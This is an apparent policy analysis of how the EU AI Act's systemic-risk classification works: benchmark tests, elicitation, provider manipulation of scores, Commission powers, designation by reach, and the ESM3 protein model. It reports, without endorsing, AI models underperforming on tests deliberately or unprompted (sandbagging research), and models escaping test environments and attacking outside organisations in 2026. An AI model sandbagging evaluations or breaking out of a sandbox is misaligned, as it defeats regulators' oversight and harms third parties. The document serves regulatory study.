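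Many available tests would be unsuitable because they measure safeguards. AILuminate, from the industry group MLCommons, covers 12 kinds of hazard and checks whether a model resists prompts designed to draw out dangerous answers. Vanschoren notes that many models fail more than 10% of the time. Even a perfect result might only show that the developer had trained the model to refuse, and the European Commission disregards safeguards in this assessment. Useful evidence would have to show what the model can do when it does not refuse.

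| Systemic risk | State of the tests in 2025, according to Vanschoren | Results that could support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Fairly mature, with tests such as Meta's CyberSecEval | The model fails at offensive tasks even with suitable tools |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Several projects under way, some of which test models without guardrails | The model helps a novice no more than an older, weaker model does |
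| Harmful manipulation | Early; in OpenAI's MakeMePay, one model tries to persuade another to transfer money | The model persuades people poorly, including in long conversations |
| Loss of control | Early; one measure is how long a task a model can complete by itself | The model cannot complete long tasks without human help |

Results of this kind go out of date quickly. The measure for loss of control is an estimate by the research organisation METR of the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Vanschoren cites a doubling time of about seven months for this length. In November 2026 METR estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months and reported that public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours. A model that passes the quick check at notification might fail it after further training.

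The tests also have gaps. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations, but many cover only a narrow aspect of safety, and many use questions written by language models, which can be unreliable. He therefore recommends combining benchmarks with other methods, such as attacks by human experts and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.

Proving that something does not happen is also statistically hard. If testers try 300 times to get useful help with an attack and never succeed, the true success rate could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 failed attempts, and these would cover only the methods the testers had thought to try.

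The claim is most plausible for a model with narrow abilities, such as a music generator that cannot write code or answer questions about biology, because its provider could show those limits with a few simple tests. The provider of a leading language model would find this much harder, because the skills that raise the model's general score, such as programming and scientific reasoning, could also help cause some of the harms the provider would have to rule out.

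## Checking a provider's evidence

AI companies usually want high benchmark scores, which attract customers and investors. A provider that contests the presumption wants a low score, because a model clearly behind the leaders may escape the duties in Article 55. The provider also runs most of the tests itself and chooses the prompts, tools and settings. The Commission therefore has to ask whether the model could have done better, even if the reported score is accurate.

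### How a test can miss a capability

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and other effort that testers use to get a model's best performance. Poor elicitation can make a model seem less capable than it is. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to reason, then made it reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" when it would otherwise have stopped. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 50% to 57%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain was two more correct answers and may have been luck. The 23-point gain that Vals AI measured when it switched on Grok 4 Fast's reasoning is much stronger evidence that settings affect scores.

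Refusals cause a similar problem. If a model refuses a dangerous task in a capability test, the tester has to decide whether it was unable to do the task or only unwilling. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted refusals by its model GPT-6 Astra as successes, which risks overstating what the model can do. A provider seeking a rebuttal would prefer to count them as failures. If a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30, it scores 40% when refusals count as failures and 70% when they count as successes.

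Leaving out tools can change which of two models scores higher. In November 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published results for its model Kimi K2 Thinking on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The model scored 23.9% without tools, against 26.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5, and 44.9% with tools such as web search, against 41.7% for GPT-5. A company in Moonshot's position could truthfully report that its model was behind by giving only the scores without tools. Some of the gain from tools comes from looking things up, but customers will use the model with a search engine too.

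A little training after the test can also raise a model's score substantially. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning, which took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Together with the longer thinking time, this raised its score on GPQA-diamond from 49.0% to 59.6%. A gain of that size would have put the hypothetical model in the JRC example ahead of GPT-4o. The fine-tuning used at most about 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the model's pre-training compute. If a provider publishes its model's parameters, almost anyone could do the same after the Commission has accepted the rebuttal.

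Contamination, where a model has seen the test questions or their answers in training, usually inflates scores. It can still help a provider, because an inflated score for the reference model makes the provider's own model look weaker. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave models a description of a software fault and asked which file contained it, without showing them the software. The models named the right file in up to 76% of cases from SWE-bench Verified, one of the benchmarks proposed for the JRC. The best result for software outside that benchmark was 53%. The models had probably memorised part of the test, although the outside projects may also have been harder.

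The scoring rule can also skew a comparison between models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026), a paper from a team at Google, presents 544 questions that people find easy and reports how 18 models did on them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to answer correctly every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. A provider could make its model look about ten points worse than an equally good reference model by applying the strict rule to its own model and taking the reference model's score from a single try. The AI Act does not specify whether a model must be able to do something reliably, or only once, for it to count as a capability.

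Some tests are too easy or too short to show what the best models can do. METR's estimate in November 2026 that public models can handle tasks that take people up to 27 hours relied on new, harder tasks. If a test only includes tasks that take people at most four hours, a model that can handle ten-hour tasks and one that can handle 27-hour tasks could both score close to 100%. A provider could therefore make a strong model look average by comparing it with others on a test that nearly every model passes. METR also found that models were improving on work that is hard to score, which benchmarks with checkable answers leave out.

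A developer can also make its model underperform on purpose. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor et al., 2025), one team fine-tuned five models and made some of them underperform under certain conditions, and another team could not reliably identify those models. Tests that looked only at the answers failed when a model imitated a weaker one well. Models may also underperform on tests without any instruction from their developer.

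Training the suspect models on the task worked better. A single correct demonstration restored their full performance. Training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that anyone had cheated. That matters less for classification, which depends on what the model can do, whatever its provider intended. The provider could object that the extra training had produced a different model, but the Commission could answer by giving the reference model the same training.

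### The measures proposed for the JRC

Hobbhahn and colleagues expect that some providers may try to score badly. A provider might weaken its model on every benchmark, or only on the one that lowers the overall score most. It might also leave the model unchanged and test it badly. They propose several countermeasures, some of which would work better than others against a determined provider.

The regulator would prescribe how to run each test. On the question-and-answer benchmarks, the model would reason step by step without worked examples, at a fixed "temperature", the setting that controls how random its answers are. On tests of tool use, the model would get a command line and tools for running Python code and editing files. The aim is only to compare models, so Hobbhahn and colleagues accept that this setup would not bring out a model's best performance.

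Fixed instructions would stop a provider from trying 20 set-ups and reporting the worst result. They would also have to cover answer length, since a short limit spoiled DeepSeek-R1's result in the study. No instructions can help if the provider tests a model that it has trained to do badly.

Hidden questions could expose some of that training, because a model taught to fail the public questions should do better on hidden ones of the same difficulty. The regulator can be sure of the gap only if it is large. With 198 questions in each set and scores near 50%, chance alone can produce a difference of up to about 10 points at 95% confidence. With 1,000 questions in each set, the limit is about 4 points. A provider close to the threshold could keep the gap well below either limit, since four answers on GPQA-diamond can be enough to change the result.

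Hidden questions also cannot reveal that a developer has suppressed a model's ability in a whole field, such as organic chemistry, because the model would fail the hidden chemistry questions too. The low score is correct if the ability is gone, but if the developer has only trained the model not to show it, a short round of further training may bring it back.

Hobbhahn and colleagues would bar providers from training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower their scores. They would use statistical analysis and whistleblowers to detect violations. Whistleblowers may be more useful here, because teaching a model to fail takes several people and leaves records. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has a tool for whistleblower reports.

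They also expect a provider to worry about its reputation, because a low score suggests a poor product. This would work if the provider had to publish the score, but notifications are confidential, so a provider could send the Commission a low score and advertise a high one. The Commission could compare the two, and a large difference would be hard to explain. Once the model is on sale, anyone can test it, including companies such as Vals AI and Artificial Analysis.

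Finally, if the regulator gets a substantially better result than the provider "with the same methods", Hobbhahn and colleagues would give the regulator's result precedence. This is the strongest of their measures, because it does not require proof that the provider cheated. But a provider that tested its model with clumsy tools, and described them honestly, could argue that the regulator's better result came from better tools, and therefore from different methods. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider deliberate underperformance easiest on tests that use tools, so the rule is weakest for the tests on which the Commission would most need it. A better rule would give precedence to the best result that anyone obtains by reasonable means, and would test the reference model by the same means.

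A company planning to mislead the Commission would have most to fear from an independent test by people with access to the model's parameters.

### What the Commission can demand

The Commission can start by requesting information. *Article 91* lets it demand the documents that a provider must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information it needs to assess compliance with the Act. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider remains responsible for the answers even if its lawyers reply.

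These fines could make a rebuttal more reliable. A provider volunteers its arguments, and it is unclear whether it could be fined merely for including a misleading table of scores. But if the Commission formally requests the same scores, it can fine the provider for a false answer. It could also request every test run, including those the provider left out of the notification. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each request for information or access restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years.

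The Commission can also test the model. Under *Article 92*, as published by the European Commission, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, but does not need the board's approval. The office can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs use the model, or by other means, including source code.

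The European Commission's implementing regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out what this access can include:

- the model's parameters and source code
- the infrastructure on which the model runs
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while the model is working
- any level of access that the provider's own employees have.

Such access would deal with many of the problems above. Testers could use the parameters to fine-tune the model and see whether a hidden ability returns. Employee-level access would let them use a version without the training or filters that make it refuse. The Commission can also set a minimum speed, so that a provider cannot spoil a long test by serving the model slowly, and can make the provider switch off logging that would record the tests, which helps keep hidden questions secret.

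The experts must be independent of every AI provider. When the Commission selects them, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with providers during at least the previous 12 months. Finding independent experts could be difficult, because many of the people best at eliciting capabilities have recently worked for the large AI companies or tested models for them. However, the regulation does not treat every past contract as disqualifying. The Commission can choose experts through an open call, keep a standing list or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. A provider can object to an expert but has no veto.

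In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage, for example to health, and evidence that at first sight shows a breach of the Act. A suspiciously low benchmark score is unlikely to be enough.

### Can the Commission use these powers to classify a model?

A request for information under Article 91 must be made to assess a provider's compliance. An evaluation under Article 92 must either assess compliance, where the information already requested is insufficient, or investigate the risks of a model already in the systemic-risk class. Neither article mentions classification as a purpose. The implementing regulation covers these evaluations and the proceedings for fines, but contains no procedure for rebuttals.

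The gap matters least while a rebuttal is pending. The provider of a model that has crossed the compute threshold must meet the full duties while the Commission considers its arguments, so the Commission can check compliance and investigate the model's risks. The results would also show how capable the model is. The provider might complain that the Commission had used the power for an unstated purpose, but the Commission could reduce that risk by mentioning the pending arguments in its request.

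The Commission may not need compulsory powers to test a model, because the provider has to substantiate its own arguments. A provider with a weak model has good reason to let the Commission run its own tests, and if a provider refuses a reasonable request to do so, the Commission can reject its arguments as insufficiently supported.

The position is less clear outside a pending rebuttal. No court has ruled on it, but the wording of the two articles suggests the following:

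| Position of the model | Request for information, Article 91 | Evaluation, Article 92 |
|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold, arguments pending | Available, including on the Article 55 duties | Available for compliance and for systemic risks |
| Above the threshold, arguments accepted | Available on the duties of all providers | Available for compliance only |
| On the market, below the threshold, not designated | Available on the duties of all providers | Available for compliance, but doubtful as a test of capability |
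| Still in development | Doubtful | Doubtful |

For a model below the compute threshold, the argument becomes circular. Under the wording of Article 51, a small model that matches the capabilities of the most advanced models already counts as a model with systemic risk. The Commission could therefore say it was checking whether the provider complied with Article 55. The provider would reply that Article 55 applies only if the model has the capabilities the Commission wants to test for.

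The scientific panel offers a partial way around this. The Commission may request information from a provider when the panel needs it for its work, which includes sending qualified alerts about models. The Commission can do this without a question of compliance, but it can request only information, not access to the model. If a model is on public sale, the AI Office can buy access like any other customer. That access is enough to run a standard benchmark, but not to remove safeguards or, in many cases, to fine-tune the model.

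### Models that are not yet on the market

Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before their release. Article 92 does not expressly give it that power, and two other provisions weigh against that reading. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union".

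Zhang Ying's Huxiu article *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) concludes that the duties depend on a model's release, because lawmakers wrote the rules for finished products. Zhang calls this a structural gap, since models can cause serious damage during internal testing.

There is also a good argument that the Act applies to a model before its release. The duty to notify the Commission often arises before training starts, which would make little sense if the Act applied only from release. Article 55 also covers risks that stem from a model's development. Someone who favours the narrower reading could answer that lawmakers wanted an early warning and left the other duties for later. The Commission's guidelines support the wider reading because they count the large pre-training run as part of a model's life, but they do not bind the courts.

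The Act applies more clearly to some unreleased models than to others. A new version from the same large pre-training run as a model already on sale counts as the same model, so the Act should cover it while the provider is still testing it. The Act should also cover a model that the provider uses only internally but needs for a service to others. The doubt is mainly about new models that have been neither released nor used for such a service, and a provider seeking an early decision on its rebuttal will often have a model of this kind.

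Two incidents in the summer of 2026 may settle whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's model Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

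The Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after it judged the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient, according to a summary of a Euronews report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The office asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

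*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could follow in December 2026 or January 2027. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, even though the Act exempts research. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the replies. If the Commission pursues the cases and a court upholds its view, the Commission would find it easier to demand tests of an unreleased model during a rebuttal.

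### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office's first formal requests, sent on 24 August 2026, were titled "Simple request for information", as Mätzler reports. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described them in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked some of the most advanced developers how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give external evaluators and how they monitor their models' use after release. It did not write to every provider, because it was already in close contact with some of them. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

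None of these reported questions was about whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class. The question about external evaluators comes closest, because a provider that already lets outsiders test its model has evidence the Commission can trust more. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request, and the company then risks a fine.

The AI Office has limited capacity to test models itself, but it should be able to run standard benchmarks. The JRC study's limits are three days and $1,000 per benchmark. Within those limits, running all six benchmarks on the 33 models in Epoch AI's mid-2025 list would take at most about 600 working days and cost at most about $200,000. That is about 17 days each for a unit of 36 people, the number Stan reported in July. The staff have other work and the list has grown, but the task is feasible, especially because few providers are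 likely to contest the presumption at the same time.

Thorough elicitation takes far more work. Testers may have to build tools for a particular model, fine-tune it and let it attempt tasks that take people a day or more. They also need computers that can run a leading model if they test its parameters outside the provider's premises. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing, according to Mätzler, and it can hire outside experts.

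In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They called on the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about compute and test results.

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers' tests for biological risks are difficult to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. This would be a particular problem for a provider that accepts that its model is among the most capable but argues that it presents no systemic risk. It might compare novices who use its model with novices who use a search engine, while another company's baseline is novices who use an older model. Even if both companies reported their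 results honestly, the Commission could not tell from them which model is more dangerous.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The AI Office is now considering a closer form of supervision called "embedded evaluation", in which independent evaluators would get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. In its *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, the European Commission invites experts to an online workshop on the subject in January 2027. The AI Office wants advice on who would qualify as an evaluator, whether evaluators should see training data and models that the provider uses only internally, and how far a provider could delay or black out their reports.

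Embedded evaluators could detect some things that a single test cannot. They might find internal results that are better than those in the notification, or learn that the company plans to train the model further in programming after the Commission decides. They could also check whether the tested model is the one the company's own engineers use.

However, the proposals so far have other aims. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends starting with three areas: how companies monitor the AI agents they use internally, what permissions and security controls those agents have, and whether the models are aligned, meaning they pursue the goals their developers intend. None of these concerns how a model ranks against its competitors. GovAI wants the assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

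The companies most likely to host embedded evaluators are also the least likely to file a rebuttal. Martino Lena reports that Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators only days after withholding its model Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI Security Institute before release, which shows how much outside access still depends on each company's choice. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories. A smaller company whose model has just crossed the threshold would probably find months of outside scrutiny more burdensome than a single well-designed test, and the test might be enough for its rebuttal.

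## How the Commission designates a model below the threshold

The Act does not presume that a model below the compute threshold poses systemic risk, so the Commission bears the burden of proving that the model belongs in the systemic-risk class. It does this by designation, a decision about one particular model.

### Two powers to designate

Article 52 gives the Commission two powers to designate a general-purpose model as one with systemic risk. Under Article 52(4), it may designate a model based on the criteria in Annex XIII, and the added duties begin when the provider learns of the decision. Under Article 52(1), it may designate a model "presenting systemic risks of which it has not been notified". In its guidelines, the Commission ties this second power to providers that should have notified it but did not. Their duties apply from the moment the model met the condition for classification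 as a model with systemic risk, and the Commission may fine them.

Suppose the Commission sends decisions to two companies on 1 March 2027. One company trained its model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the Commission designates the model on the Annex XIII criteria, so the company's added duties start that day. The other company's model passed 10^25 FLOP on 1 June 2026, but the company never notified the Commission. Its duties started then, so it may already be in breach for failing to carry out evaluations and report incidents over the past nine months.

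The wording of Article 52(1) is broader than the Commission's account of it because it does not mention the compute threshold. Read literally, it also requires a provider to notify the Commission of a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP that matches the best models, and the Commission could designate that model and apply the resulting duties retroactively. The guidelines rule this out for now. Under them, providers have no duty to notify such a model, and the Commission could hardly fine a company for relying on its own guidelines.

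The guidelines describe a hearing for providers whose rebuttal the Commission intends to reject, but no procedure for designation. The provider should still get a chance to respond, because Article 41 of the Charter gives anyone facing an adverse individual decision by an EU institution the right to be heard first. Neither the Act nor the guidelines set a time limit for the Commission.

### What the Annex XIII criteria measure

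The annex, as reproduced in Better Regulation's *Annex XIII* and by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists seven criteria. The Commission must take all of them into account, but the annex gives them no weights and sets a numerical threshold for only one.

| Criterion | Counting or testing | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | Counting | A mixture-of-experts model has one total for all its parameters and a much smaller one for those it uses per token |
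| (b) Quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens | Counting for size, judgement for quality | Quality has no agreed unit |
| (c) Training compute, or the cost, time or energy of training | Counting or estimating | The figure is below the threshold by assumption |
| (d) Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each | Reading the specification, then testing | The Commission needs a separate standard for each type |
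| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including tasks done without extra training, adaptability, autonomy, scalability and tools | Testing | Results depend on the test conditions |
| (f) High impact on the EU market through reach | Counting business users | Many companies may offer the same model |
| (g) Number of registered end users | Counting | Some services need no registration |

Parameters, data and compute are easy to count, but any two largely determine the third, because a language model's training compute follows from its parameters and training tokens. A model below the threshold will usually have low figures for all three. That is a poor reason to leave it out of the class, because the models most worth designating on capabilities are those that achieve a lot with modest inputs. Data quality adds more information, since unusually good data would help to explain why a small model performs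 well.

The Commission therefore has to rely mainly on criterion (e) if it wants to designate a model for its capabilities. Each part of that criterion needs a different kind of test:

- **Tasks without additional training.** Testers give the released model many kinds of task and count those it can do. The total depends on how they divide up tasks, for instance on whether translating from French and from Finnish is one task or two.
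- **Adaptability.** Testers train the model briefly on something new and measure how much it improves. A thousand worked examples raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct by about ten points on GPQA-diamond, with some help from longer thinking time, so this part can matter a good deal.
- **Autonomy.** Testers give the model longer and longer tasks and see how far it gets without human help, as METR does.
- **Scalability.** The annex does not define it. It could mean that the model improves when it has more compute at the time of use, or that a company can cheaply run thousands of copies.
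- **Tools.** A list of the tools is a matter of record, but only tests with and without them can establish how much difference they make.

The European Commission states in an FAQ that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" when it designates a model. In an earlier FAQ, a copy of which is posted online, it gives "reach, scalability, or scaffolding" as examples of how a model below the state of the art may present systemic risk. Scaffolding is software around a model that breaks a job into steps, stores notes and calls tools.

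A model's provider often does not write the scaffolding, so it might face designation because another company published a program that turns its modest model into a capable hacking agent. The provider could object that the capability belongs to the whole system, not the model. The Commission could answer that criterion (e) expressly includes the tools a model has access to, and that a weaker model would fail with the same program. A fair test would also run the leading models with that program.

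Capabilities of this kind may appear only after release. *Recital 111* of the Act acknowledges that people may understand a model's full capabilities better once it is on the market. Designation suits such cases better than notification because the Commission can wait for evidence from actual use.

Article 51(1)(b) and Recital 111 differ on how capable the model must be. Under the article, its capabilities or impact must be equivalent to those in point (a), which refers to the most advanced models. Under Recital 111, they must be equivalent to "those captured by the set threshold". Llama 3.1 405B, for example, was trained with nearly four times the threshold compute but scored well below GPT-4o in the JRC example. The Commission could designate a small model for matching Llama under the recital, but under the article it could do so only if Llama itself still counted among the most advanced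 models. The article prevails, so the Commission would be safer comparing the model with current leaders.

The Commission can amend the annex by delegated act to specify and update the criteria. It could use this power to say how much each criterion counts, or to add a threshold for the number of end users.

### Counting a model's users

The annex sets only one numerical threshold. If at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to a model, the Commission must presume that the model has a high impact on the market through its reach. This presumption settles only criterion (f). The Commission must still weigh the other criteria and decide whether to designate the model, whereas passing 10^25 FLOP is enough to place a model in the class.

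The Digital Markets Act also uses a figure of 10,000 business users, but combines it with 45 million monthly end users. Annex XIII uses the figure alone and includes business users to whom the model has been made available, whether or not they use it. A cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock offers models from several developers to the same customers, so if it has 10,000 registered business customers in the EU, every model in its catalogue arguably meets this criterion, including some that hardly anyone runs. But an open-weight model that 50,000 companies download and run themselves may have no registered users.

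*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another external study for the JRC, proposes measuring a model's reach by the number of people who interact with it directly, for instance by typing a question into a chatbot. The count excludes people who only read an article that a model wrote, since otherwise the major models would reach almost every internet user.

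A model's host would report its number of users each month. For a website or app, the host would count registered users who sent more than a set number of requests, and IP addresses where registration wasn't required. For an API, it would count the customers who sent requests. The minimum number of requests should be above one, to leave out people who only tried the model once, but low enough to include casual users.

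API customers are the main problem because a single customer may run an app with a million users. Röttger and colleagues deal with this by having the app's operator report too. The figures below are invented to show the effect.

| Where people use the model | Who reports | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's chatbot, with an account | Developer | 2,000,000 |
| Same chatbot, without an account | Developer, from internet addresses | 300,000 |
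| Cloud company's API | Cloud company | 4,000 |
| Homework app built on that API | App operator | 1,500,000 |

The total is about 3.8 million users. Without the app operator's report, the Commission would count only 2.3 million, missing about 40%. Someone who uses both the chatbot and the app counts twice, but Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to have a negligible effect overall.

They reject two other methods. Downloads, search traffic and news mentions indicate how popular a model is, but not how many people in the EU used it last month. Surveys fail because the Act classifies models, and people who know they use ChatGPT often don't know which model or version answers them. The enforcement authority would also have to repeat a large survey in every member state very often.

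The proposal has two thresholds. Companies would have to report once their models together had users numbering in the thousands, and Röttger and colleagues expect this would cover hundreds of companies. Reach would become relevant to a model's classification at a much higher level, probably in the millions of users. Röttger and colleagues cannot give exact numbers without data that only the reports would supply, so they suggest collecting reports for several months before setting the thresholds.

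The study does not settle whether the Commission could require such reports. Röttger and colleagues use "provider" more broadly than the Act does, to mean any company that makes a model available to users, including one that hosts another developer's model. The Commission can ask the model's developer for information, but the developer may not know how many people use its open-weight model on other companies' servers. Full monthly reporting would probably need voluntary cooperation or new legislation.

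### Whether reach alone is enough

Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned with bias. If a chatbot argues against AI regulation whenever asked about it, the effect on one user is small, but over millions of users it could shift public opinion. The same applies to stereotypes about women or ethnic groups, and to mistakes about climate change. Any reasonably capable language model can have these faults. Röttger and colleagues think these harms are less severe than the disasters people fear from the most capable models, but are almost certainly already happening because they arise from ordinary use.

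Several texts suggest that the Commission could designate a model for its impact alone. Article 51(1)(b) refers to capabilities *or* an impact. Recital 111 treats a "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach" as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models "or from other models that have an equivalent impact".

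The difficulty is that Article 3(65) requires a systemic risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Reach appears later in the definition, but only as one way such a risk can have a significant impact on the market. A provider could quote the JRC study to argue that if any reasonably capable model can spread bias, the risk is hardly specific to the capabilities of the best ones. Recital 111, on classification, also says that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities".

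The Commission's guidelines make its position harder to defend. If a model without high-impact capabilities presents no systemic risk when a provider contests the presumption, the same should be true when the Commission designates a model. The Commission could then never designate such a model, however many people used it, and the word "impact" in Article 51(1)(b) would have little purpose.

The texts fit together better if the risk must stem from something the leading models do especially well, while the designated model only needs to have an equivalent impact. For example, the risk might stem from the power to persuade. If a leading model changes the political views of 2 in 1,000 of its 5 million users, it affects 10,000 people. A weaker model that changes the views of only 1 in 2,000 of its 40 million users affects 20,000. The Commission could reasonably call the weaker model's impact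 equivalent, but it would need evidence of the effect on each user as well as the number of users, so it could not avoid testing.

No court has ruled on this, and designating a model based on user numbers alone would be risky for the Commission. Röttger and colleagues propose reach only as one criterion among others. The Commission would have a much stronger case against a model that is close to the leading models and also has tens of millions of users.

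Policy considerations also weigh against designating models because of their reach. Some duties for systemic-risk models, such as protecting the parameters from theft, do little against political bias. Röttger and colleagues found that most of the other measures in the third draft of the Code of Practice could cover bias, for instance if providers included bias tests in their risk reports. But none of the four risks given special attention in the draft came from reach. Designating popular but weaker models would also subject more providers to these duties and take up the time of the AI Office, which has few staff.

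### Alerts from the scientific panel

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. Under Article 90, the panel can send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" (point (a)) or meets the conditions of Article 51 (point (b)).

Article 52(4) refers only to qualified alerts under point (a) of Article 90(1), which is odd because point (b) is the one about classification. An alert that a small model scores as well as the leading models would fall under point (b), while point (a) requires a specific danger, such as a model that can break into software used by European hospitals. Article 51(1)(b), however, refers to qualified alerts without distinguishing between the two kinds.

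The difference should rarely affect the outcome, because the Commission can investigate after an alert under point (b) and then designate the model on its own initiative. A careful panel would describe both the danger and the capabilities, to prevent later disputes about which kind of alert it had sent.

An alert must name a contact point for the provider and set out the facts and the panel's reasons. A majority of all members must support the alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), which reproduces the EU's rules for the panel. The European Commission has appointed 60 experts to the panel, so an alert needs at least 31 votes. The members include Marius Hobbhahn, one of the researchers who proposed the JRC's benchmark method.

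An alert also strengthens the Commission's doubtful claim that it may test the capabilities of a model below the threshold. Under Article 90(2), the Commission may use its powers after an alert "for the purpose of assessing the matter", once it has informed the AI Board. If the matter is whether the model belongs in the systemic-risk class, this seems to cover a capability test. The provider could still reply that Article 92 has its own conditions and that an alert does not remove them.

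The European Commission's account of the panel's meeting on 23 November 2026 mentions no qualified alert. The panel has helped with enforcement by contributing questions to the requests for information sent to OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Asking for a reassessment

A provider whose model the Commission designated under Article 52(4) can ask for a reassessment after six months. If the decision dates from 1 March 2027, the provider can ask from 1 September. The Commission must take the request into account but does not have to reassess the model. If it does reassess the model and confirms the designation on 1 December, the provider has to wait until 1 June 2028 to ask again.

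The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". A fall in the number of users would qualify. So would the release of much better models, because the designated model might no longer match the most advanced ones. New safeguards probably would not qualify, because the Commission also does not accept safeguards as grounds for a rebuttal.

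Suppose the Commission designated a model because of a test score, and the provider later discovers that the testers used the wrong settings. Although the discovery is new, the mistake was there from the start, so it is doubtful whether it has "arisen since" the decision. A provider that thinks the original decision was wrong is therefore safer challenging it in the General Court, normally within two months, without waiting for the six months to pass.

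The six-month wait suits designations based on a model's capabilities better than those based on its number of users. Röttger and colleagues think a class based on user numbers would need checking about once a month, because people switch models quickly. Under the Act, a provider whose users moved to a rival's model in the second month would keep the full duties for at least four more months, unless the Commission acted sooner.

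### ESM3, a model for designing proteins

ESM3 is a family of models that work with proteins much as language models work with text. A user supplies part of what is known about a protein, such as a fragment of its sequence, its three-dimensional structure or keywords for its function, and the model fills in the rest. The company EvolutionaryScale offers three sizes, with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest, but the other two are available only through an API with safety filters.

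*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith et al., 2026) argues that the Commission should designate ESM3 because the model could make biological weapons easier to develop. The paper divides an attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judges that access to ESM3 could make four of them easier.

Qureshi and colleagues reason that small gains multiply. If an attacker has an even chance at each of seven independent steps, the plan succeeds about 0.8% of the time. Raising the chance to 60% at four of the steps doubles this to about 1.6%, though no single step has become easy. These percentages are illustrative, and Qureshi and colleagues have no measured ones. They acknowledge that they based their ratings on ESM3's documentation and their own judgement, and they cite other researchers who think today's biological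 tools are unlikely to add much to the real risk.

The Commission can designate ESM3 under Article 52(4) only if it is a general-purpose model. The best argument that it is comes from Recital 98, which treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision. Even the smallest ESM3 model has 1.4 billion parameters. ESM3 can also do several things, such as designing new proteins and predicting the structure and function of proteins.

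The Commission's guidelines, however, suggest that ESM3 is not a general-purpose model. Their indicative test requires a model to generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission explains that language gives a model a wider range of abilities than anything else. It lists a model trained specifically to model weather patterns or physical systems as an example of one that is not general-purpose, and ESM3 resembles that model more than it resembles a chatbot. Qureshi and colleagues concede that ESM3 falls outside the rules under the guidelines.

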